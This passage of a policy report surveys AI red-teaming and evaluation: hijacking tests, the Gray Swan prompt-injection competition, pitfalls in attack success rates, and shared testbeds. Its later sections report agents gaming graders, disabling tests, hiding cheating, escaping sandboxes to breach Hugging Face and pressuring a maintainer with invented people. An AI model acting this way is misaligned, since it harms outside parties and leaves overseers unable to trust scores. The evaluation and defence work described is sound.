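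The other document, NIST AI 800-1, a guide to preventing the misuse of foundation models, has much more on that. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the US AI Safety Institute issued a second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have finished the guide since. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists its status from that date as "processing consultation".

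AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, days after the second draft came out, which also ended the companies' duty to report red-team results. Only two parts of the assigned work remain, a page on who should carry out attacks and an unfinished draft on how to carry them out.

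NIST has since shifted its focus towards agents. CAISI asked the public how to protect them in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and in November 2026 NIST published a draft classification of attacks that focuses on agents. AI 800-1 is about misuse, where the attacker is the person using the model. When someone hijacks an email agent, the user is the victim and the attacker may be a stranger who has sent a message. Most of the procedure in AI 800-1 works for both misuse and hijacking.

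### The steps of an exercise

Suppose the accounting firm hires a red team before it buys the email agent. The team starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they know. The attacker might be a stranger who wants the payroll file and can email the firm's clerks but can't see the agent's instructions. The team would need a separate threat model for an employee who can change the agent's settings, because an agent that resists the stranger's attacks may still be vulnerable to the employee's.

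The team and the firm then agree on the scope, including which version of the agent to attack and what to leave alone, such as real clients' mail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, recommends considering every level of access a real attacker might have. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. The firm's mail filter might stop an attack that works on the bare model, or the product might introduce a weakness that the model alone lacks.

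The attackers should have the skills for the task, be independent of the developer, and have no reason to want to fail. They should know at least as much about the system as a real attacker would. Because a hired team may have three days while a criminal group may have months, the institute proposes making the team's job easier, for example by giving it extra access or dividing a complicated task into parts. It also suggests that developers waive their terms of service and legal claims for the red team, because an attack might otherwise breach those terms.

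Everyone in the exercise needs to know what counts as success, so the criterion should be easy to check, like "the agent sent the payroll file to an outside address" rather than "the agent behaved unsafely." When the real goal would be dangerous or illegal, the team uses a stand-in, such as a file of invented salaries. The institute says a stand-in should be at least as easy to achieve as the real harm. If it is harder, the team's failure is weak evidence that a criminal would fail too.

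*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from the company Scale AI (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), likewise recommends agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. It also treats refusing a legitimate request as a failure. For example, an email agent that refuses to open any message is very hard to hijack, but it can't do its job.

During the exercise, the institute's list of what the team should record covers the risk, the goal, the team's expertise, its time, resources and level of access, how far it succeeded, and how its members interpreted the outcome. Finally, the team reports its findings to the developer. The institute asks developers to consider how soon they will learn of a flaw compared with the public, and whether they can fix it quickly, since criminals can use a published attack until then. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version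 1.0* (2026), from a non-profit that publishes software-security guides, divides the work into eight phases and ends with remediation, for which a red team can recommend repairs but usually only the vendor can make them.

### The hijacking tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute worked with UK AISI on an early government exercise of this kind. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post that now appears under the institute's later name, CAISI, describes the tests. The institute used AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent receives a legitimate task and comes across data containing instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the harmful task.

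The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. The two institutes' red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and scoring them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which the team had not designed them for.

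The model had become resistant to familiar attacks but was still easy to hijack with unfamiliar ones. Both percentages describe a model from October 2024, so they don't show how products on sale now would perform. But any agent trained against a published set of attacks can have the same weakness.

The institute also compared five harmful tasks, which the agent carried out 57% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between tasks. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which would let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. It less often completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. An average also gives these tasks the same weight as sending a stranger a harmless email.

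When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, nearly all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks almost never worked, while others worked only some of the time.

### The Gray Swan competition

A small team of specialists can think of only a limited number of attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to try, with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

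To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and then hide it from the user. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker had to get the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the agent's final reply for concealment. Participants controlled only one piece of text in the data the agent read, but they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause, which is more than real attackers usually know.

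The participants succeeded 8,648 times and breached every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on hard science questions correlated only weakly with their resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so a longer competition would probably have produced more.

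Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 scenarios and nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit a weakness in how many models follow instructions.

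An attacker could therefore develop an attack on the model that is hardest to attack, and it would have a good chance of working on many others. This is a reason not to rely on each developer to fix the problem through training. Dziemian and colleagues recommend also restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses its actions.

The comparison between models has some weaknesses. Gray Swan switched off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper and nobody from Google did, but participants saw only anonymous names for the models, so they could not easily have favoured one company. The models also date from 2025, and Google's had already improved by the time of the rerun, when 16% of the attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45%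 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Exercises with the public

NIST has also had outsiders use its guidance to red-team products. In October 2024, ARIA, a NIST programme for testing AI in realistic use, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Will Knight described it in *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Wired, August 2025). A few dozen researchers attacked several products, including Meta's Llama model and a generator of video avatars, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. The researchers used the risk categories in AI 600-1, some of which they found too loosely defined to be useful.

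NIST had not published the report on the exercise when Knight wrote about it. His unnamed sources said it was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The 139 flaws mattered most to the companies whose products had them, but anyone applying AI 600-1 could have benefited from the criticism of its categories.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming exercise with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 and published a report on it in February 2025. Participants from nine Asian countries, 54 in person and more than 300 online, tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes in English and in local languages. Local participants were useful because testers from other countries may not recognize a sentence about an ethnic group as an offensive stereotype.

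### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

A reader might put the 81% from January 2025 next to the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and conclude that agents had become about 160 times safer. But the 81% is for the best attack that a specialist team could devise, while the 0.5% includes every failed experiment by every participant. Even within the Gray Swan study, the result depends on what one counts:

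| What the percentage counts | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and hid it | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which it took the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Previously successful attacks that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 does better in every row, but its advantage ranges from a factor of 18 to less than three. The success rate for the competition as a whole also depends on the denominator. Participants could experiment freely and then submit their best attacks for judging, so their 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

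*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates fail to meet at least one of two conditions for a meaningful comparison. Both rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each exercise must measure its quantity accurately. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition.

The number of tries is a common reason for failing the first condition. If an attack has a probability p of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Three invented agents show the effect:

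| Agent | Success rate with one try per attack | Success rate with 25 tries per attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: every attack has a 20% chance on each try | 20% | 99.6% |
| B: every attack has a 5% chance on each try | 5% | 72% |
| C: one attack in five always works, the rest never do | 20% | 20% |

If one laboratory tests A with a single attempt and another tests B with 25, they will report success rates of 20% and 72%. B will look much more vulnerable, although each attempt is only a quarter as likely to succeed against it. A reader cannot convert one kind of rate into the other, because A and C have the same rate after one attempt and very different rates after 25. The reader would need the full record of attempts to tell A and C apart.

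Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison with this flaw. In it, researchers reported that their own method of attacking a Llama 2 model succeeded 89% of the time and a rival method 31%. Their method had 392 chances at each harmful request, while the rival was scored on a single response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In a related experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to make the answers more varied. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% reported for the best of 17 specialised attack methods, although the two studies used different graders.

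Their second condition can fail because of the grader. Suppose attackers breach each of two systems half the time, and a grader correctly judges 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, it recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the reported rate is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%. On the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The systems are equally vulnerable, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a real example in which graders often mistook one Claude model's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely made this error with other models.

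The test requests can also be flawed. One widely used set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the other nine might look unsafe even though it had done little wrong.

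Rates measured under different threat models can be almost unrelated. Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model. In their test, the user was the attacker. The figures can help a developer who worries about customers misusing a model, but they don't measure whether a stranger's email can hijack the accounting firm's agent.

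### What a standards body can add

A standard set of attacks would soon go out of date, as the jump from 11% to 81% suggests. NIST could do more by standardising how people describe an exercise. The November draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two laboratories that use its terms can at least establish whether they have tested against the same kind of attacker. The draft also adds an index of attacks on agents, so that testers can cite a specific entry in their reports. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

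Evaluators who use the same terms may still define a successful attack differently. AgentDojo counts a hijacking whether or not the user could have noticed it, while most Gray Swan scenarios required the attack to be concealed from the user, which cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly in half. Both rules are reasonable, and a standards body could define each and ask evaluators to report results under both, as well as after one attempt and after a fixed larger number.

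Reporting would be the easiest part to improve. AI 800-1 already calls for reporting the red team's expertise, time and access, but its list for red-team exercises omits the number of attempts and the grader's error rate for each model. NIST could add both before it finishes the document, along with results for each harmful task. NIST could not make companies report this information, but customers could, by refusing to consider an attack success rate without it.

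The centre can also improve exercises that others run. It published its additions to AgentDojo, including tests for malicious programs, bulk data theft and automated phishing. It also helped design the analysis of the Gray Swan competition. The centre and UK AISI are to receive the full competition data, whereas each company gets only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. This gives the two institutes an unusual view across competing products, but they will keep that access only if the competition's organisers and sponsors continue to agree to it.

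### Discovery or measurement

A single successful attack proves that a flaw exists, even if the exercise had no random sample and the attackers' skills varied widely. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their criticism of success rates does not apply to it. The Arlington exercise produced 139 such findings, which a developer could start fixing immediately even though they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

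A red-teaming exercise that finds no flaws is much less informative than one that finds some. If 300 attempts all fail, a standard rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 1% (3 divided by 300). That estimate applies only to further attempts of the same kind. A real attacker can try something else, and no statistical formula can estimate the chance that an untried idea will work.

Red-teaming that measures security, rather than only finding flaws, could help buyers choose between models, since all 13 models in the Gray Swan study had flaws. CAISI argues that competitions and comparative tests can inform users about the risks of different models. The data give some support for this. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160, and the Claude models resisted best in both the competition and the rerun. The order was less stable among the weaker models. Gemini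 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst in the competition, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the rerun.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. They describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than a real attacker would. But the rates may still understate the risk, because the average includes beginners' failures and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A criminal with their skills might succeed in far more than 0.5% of attempts, even with less information.

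The two purposes also call for different exercises. To find flaws, an organiser should let people copy one another's tricks and pursue whatever is working. To compare models, it should have people of similar skill spend similar effort on each one. A good compromise is to hold an open contest first and then run the resulting attacks on every model under the same rules, as Gray Swan did. If there is only enough money for one exercise, it should go to finding flaws, because without new attacks the comparison soon measures only resistance to old ones. Gray Swan plans to hold new competitions every quarter for this reason. After a vendor repairs its agent, rerunning the old attacks will show whether they still work, but a new round of attackers is needed to find out whether a slightly different email gets through.

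## Shared testbeds and how they fail

When two vendors test their own email agents, each chooses its own mailboxes and scoring program, so a customer can't tell whether the higher score reflects a better agent or an easier test. A shared testbed removes that doubt because one host runs and scores every product. A national measurement laboratory can be a neutral host because it sells no AI. Governments elsewhere, including in Europe, also fund shared test facilities.

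The host can also sequester its data, which means withholding it from developers so that they can't train their agents on it. Suppose an agent completes 75% of tasks it has never seen, but its developer trained it on a fifth of the test's questions, which it now always gets right. It will score 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 100% = 80%. The five extra points exceed the 3.7-point margin of error calculated earlier for a 200-question test, which doesn't account for this kind of contamination. Sequestering also allows the host to use data that its owners can't publish. The accounting firm can't put its clients' letters online, but it might lend them to a host that promised to keep them private.

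### The face recognition precedent

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, in a programme it now calls the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Since 2017, vendors have been able to submit products at almost any time. A vendor sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs on its own computers against photographs it does not release, including visa pictures and police mugshots. NIST then publishes the results under the vendor's name.

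No law requires vendors to take part. They joined because the test is free and few of them could assemble millions of such photographs themselves. A good result is also valuable advertising, since government agencies buy much of this technology and consult NIST's rankings when they choose a supplier. Once the leading vendors had joined, a newcomer without a NIST result had to explain why it lacked one. The risks were fairly small because compiled code is hard to copy and a vendor with a poor result could submit a better version a few months later.

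The tests showed rapid progress, with NIST reporting in 2018 that the best program failed in 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. They also exposed a problem that vendors had little reason to advertise. In December 2019 NIST published a study of 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs were much more likely to mistake one person for another when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white, often by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST could study these differences using the programs that vendors had volunteered for a comparison of accuracy.

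NIST's face recognition test could only cover companies that took part. Amazon, which was then selling face recognition to police forces, had not submitted its product. That product was a cloud service, and NIST had designed the test for software that vendors could hand over.

### Dioptra and ARIA

NIST has since built test environments for other kinds of AI. Dioptra, which it released in July 2024 together with the Generative AI Profile, is free software for measuring how much an attack degrades a model. The user loads a model and a dataset, picks an attack and perhaps a defence, and runs the same test with and without them.

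In an invented example, a program that sorts scanned invoices into genuine and fraudulent classifies 96% correctly, but only 60% after an attacker makes small changes to the images. Adding a defence raises its accuracy on altered invoices to 85% but lowers it on untouched ones to 94%. A Dioptra user can weigh the 25-point gain against the 2-point loss, and other people can repeat the experiment with the same settings. But users run Dioptra on their own computers with data and attacks of their choice, so it provides shared tools but no neutral host for the tests.

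ARIA, the programme behind the Arlington red-teaming exercise, was more ambitious. NIST announced it in May 2024 as a way to test AI systems in three layers. Model testing checks how a system responds to set questions. Red-teamers then attack the system, and in field testing people use it roughly as they normally would. A field test of the email agent might reveal that clerks approve its drafts without reading them, which a benchmark could not show.

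NIST tried the method in a pilot, ARIA 0.1, on applications built around language models. The three harmless scenarios were withholding spoilers for television programmes, planning meals and giving travel advice. The spoilers stood in for confidential information, so testers could study leaks without handling real secrets. NIST does not appear to have followed the pilot with a regular evaluation that any developer can join. Field testing is hard to offer regularly to all developers, because each new product needs a new group of people to spend time using it.

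### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's latest testbed is closer to the face recognition model. NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026, and anyone who accepts its rules can ask to join. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and they learn how leading models do on that task without having to organise the test. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data.

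In all three of the first tasks, the model receives an image and some text and has to give a written answer. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their size and scoring rules:

| Task | Why it matters | Trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | These tiny structures trap single electrons, and researchers still tune them largely by intuition and trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
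| Human genome variant curation | Laboratories validate sequencing technology and clinical tests against carefully checked sets of genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety event recognition | People struggle to watch a large number of image feeds continuously | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Each scoring rule contains a judgement about which mistakes matter. An average error rate counts them all equally. Mean squared error squares the size of each mistake before averaging, so one answer that is wrong by ten units counts as much as a hundred that are wrong by one. A detection cost function weighs missed events against false alarms. In its usual form, it is:

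Cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false-alarm rate × share of images without one)

Suppose 1% of images show an emergency. Model A misses 10% of the emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images, while Model B misses 2% and raises a false alarm on 10%. A is better if a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, with a weighted error of about 0.03 per image against 0.10 for B, but B is better if a miss counts 500 times as much, with 0.20 against 0.52 for A. A fire service and a shopping centre could reasonably want different models, but a leaderboard with one set of weights can rank only one model first.

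In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) describes four phases without giving dates. In the current phase, NIST will accept very few new tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside collaborators. It will then accept a small number to add new kinds of task, then a large number, and eventually a continuing flow. The pace depends on NIST's capacity and on how many organisations want to join. NIST's goal is a fully automated system with hundreds of tasks, covering leading models from companies and universities as well as open-source ones.

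NIST plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score on each task, with a measure of uncertainty. At launch it had results from only one model, an open-source release from autumn 2025 listed as "Example Model 1".

On its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, NIST says it will protect participants' data and models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that is not secret. NIST also warns that scores on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones. For example, a model that reads genome images well may read invoices poorly.

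Model developers do not yet have the incentives to join AITE that vendors had to join NIST's face recognition tests. NIST measured exactly what agencies buying face recognition wanted to know. Few customers choose a general-purpose model for its skill with quantum dots, so a high rank may bring in few sales, while a low one still appears under the model's name. If data providers such as hospitals and government departments contributed tasks for which they intended to buy a model, a developer that did not take part might lose the sale.

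If AITE becomes popular, NIST will have to watch how often developers resubmit. Developers can learn a little about the hidden data from each published score. They can also benefit from chance. If a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and chance affects each score independently, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. NIST's face recognition tests restrict how often a vendor can submit, partly because of limited capacity, and this also limits what vendors can gain from repeated submissions.

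### Testing a model without seeing it

Face recognition vendors could give NIST a program to test, but developers of the most advanced AI models usually keep them on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet. A host that tests a model this way reveals its secret questions to the developer and has to trust the developer not to keep them. The developer could instead give the model to the host, but the model may be its most valuable property.

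In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined that could help with this problem. NIST's *Announcement* describes OpenMined as a non-profit that develops open-source software for secure computation between organisations. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse non-public information without seeing it. Typically, a researcher writes the code for an analysis, the data owner approves and runs it, and only the agreed result leaves the owner's computers.

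Methods like this might one day let an evaluator score a closed model on private medical records without the developer seeing the records or the evaluator seeing the model's inner workings. The agreement is for research, so it doesn't guarantee the methods will be practical for the largest models. Privacy can also make scores harder to check, because an evaluator that receives only a score can't read the transcripts of what the model did. CAISI has needed its transcripts to find out that some scores were wrong.

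### Agents that cheat

In late 2025 CAISI searched the logs of its past tests for AI agents that had cheated. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the findings, say a model cheats when it exploits a mismatch between the skill a task should measure and the task's design, so that success no longer demonstrates the skill. Under this definition, a model can cheat without intending to deceive anyone.

They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent gets information that improperly gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing what the task was meant to require.

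| Benchmark | What agents did | Type | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (puzzles from hacking competitions) | Found answers and walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in open-source software) | Looked up newer versions of the code, in which someone had fixed the bug | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
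| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or added code that only helped to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target server by overloading it, without using the flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

To find these cases, CAISI had a language model read the transcripts, and people then checked every successful case it flagged. The reviewers could remove false positives but would not have seen cases the language model missed, so the true rates could be higher, and CAISI presents its figures as lower bounds. It also warns against using the figures to rank models, because it collected the logs for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts on each benchmark.

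The rates exclude cheating that failed, which was much more common. In one analysis, all 14 models guessed the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none of the guesses was right. Some agents edited their own copy of a target program to remove its protections, which had no effect on the real target.

Even a tiny average rate of grader gaming can affect one model's score. In the SWE-bench analysis, five models each tried 498 tasks once, producing about 2,500 logs. Grader gaming succeeded in only five logs, or 0.2%, but all five came from OpenAI's o4-mini and raised its score by one percentage point. The 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench is more serious than it looks because it is a share of all attempts, including failures. If a model appeared to solve 20% of the tasks and cheated on 4.8%, nearly a quarter of its successes would be false.

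CAISI advises other evaluators to read transcripts, close loopholes and tell the agent the rules. It also wants evaluators to agree on what agents may use for each benchmark. Internet access is the most obvious thing to agree on, since it was a common cause of solution contamination. Removing access doesn't prevent every case, though. CAISI once found that agents had discovered an answer in a configuration file left in the test environment.

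UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had seen cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looks closely at tests of hacking skill, in which an agent must find a hidden string of characters while following a set of rules. Every model analysed sometimes tried to break the rules unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That figure counts attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's rates for successful cheating. It is also a lower bound, because UK AISI used an automated monitor that can miss cases.

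Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. UK AISI suggests that training methods strongly affect how often models cheat, which would mean developers can reduce it.

Evaluators can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. The models in UK AISI's study did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood the rules. Reading a model's written reasoning was not enough either, because agents often cheated without mentioning it there. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI therefore has people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result. To its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

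This work slows testing, and sometimes the result is still unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that METR, which measures how long AI models can work on their own, could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat too often.

Cheating can also put the testbed at risk. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The agent tried to get into UK AISI's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI acknowledges that it could have worked against less secure systems.

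### Agents that reached outside systems

Later in July 2026, OpenAI and UK AISI each discovered that agents under test had acted against outside organisations without being told to. In an earlier case, which Fortune also describes, Anthropic instructed a version of its Mythos model to try to break out of an offline sandbox (an isolated test environment), and it succeeded.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a test of several models' hacking skills, run with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have. The models worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could fetch software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They found previously unknown flaws in this service and used the service to get online and leave messages for one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems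 and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while searching for solutions to their test tasks.

Some of those tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Many agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they continued because the benchmark's public documentation indicated that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the agents' attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

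On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials. The next day, its investigators connected the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused the internal software service to break down. Security staff rebuilt it, but those in charge of the response did not realise what the messages meant. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a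 day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It is also separating risky work more strictly from the internet. It expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox would.

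The agents at UK AISI had no need to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, it had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it did both to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says several attempts came close to succeeding and only human vigilance stopped them.

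The activity started on 25 July and continued for three days. On 28 July UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later found that errors in some task instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct instructions, so the errors can't be the whole explanation.

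UK AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, along with finer controls on what agents can reach. Its evaluators must now justify internet access for each test and will check more carefully that every task has a legitimate solution. UK AISI also plans an outside review by METR. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during its own tests.

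The two cases also damaged the measurements. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs at UK AISI, but reporting a rate of 21% with the usual margin of error would be a mistake, because the usual formulas assume that one run doesn't influence the next. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, agents with separate tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work, so their results no longer showed what a single agent could do.

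### Realism against containment

UK AISI had good reason to allow internet access, since human attackers have it and an agent may need to download tools. A test without it could underestimate what a model can do, and a government might then treat a dangerous model as harmless. CAISI allowed access on SWE-bench Verified because the agents needed to install software.

Internet access can also make a test less realistic in some ways, however. An agent working on an old bug can find the published fix online, while a programmer facing a new bug has no such fix to look up. This can weaken the test's result even when the agent harms nobody.

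*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats fidelity (how closely a test resembles real use) and containment as separate requirements. Under its weakest-link rule, a claim about a product in use can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it depends on, so good containment can't make up for poor fidelity. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests with no containment failure, then handles a real object unsafely because the simulation had idealised how its gripper gives under pressure.

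Evaluators have options between an open connection and complete isolation. They can copy the websites and software that an agent needs into the testbed, leaving out anything that contains the answers. They can also let the agent reach a short list of approved addresses and record all the traffic. Copies take work to build and go out of date, and approved connections can have flaws. OpenAI had tried a limited connection, and the agents got out through the software service that provided it.

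An agent may also behave differently in an imperfect copy. If it can tell that its surroundings are artificial, it may act more carefully than in real use, or less carefully because nothing seems to be at stake. UK AISI's evidence so far is mixed, and it still can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far the agent took them to be part of a fictional exercise.

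In October 2026, NIST's CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary advice on containment in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It recommends giving agents only the access their task requires and sending any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible. It also advises evaluators to tell agents what is out of bounds, to have a quick way to shut them down and, where possible, to use each test environment only once, which makes it harder for an agent to leave messages for the next one.

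The agencies tell evaluators to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. But UK AISI had not told its own agents to keep away from real people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) needed that instruction.

How much access an agent needs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A simulated office with no outside connection is usually enough to test whether a hostile message can hijack the email agent. Measuring the most damage a capable model could do as a hacker may require removing safeguards and providing more realistic targets. The model will then probably behave worse than it would for customers. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it tested them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

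AITE's first three tasks avoid most of these problems because a model only has to look at an image and write an answer. For the same reason, the results will provide little evidence about agents. If NIST adds tasks in which agents use software, it will have to protect both the outside world and the testbed itself, where an agent that broke out of its own test could find other companies' models and the data providers' confidential records.

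## Voluntary government testing of the most advanced models

A government that wants to test a closed model before release needs either a legal right to demand access or the developer's consent. The United States has relied on consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed with its successor, CAISI, on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

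### What a testing agreement gives each side

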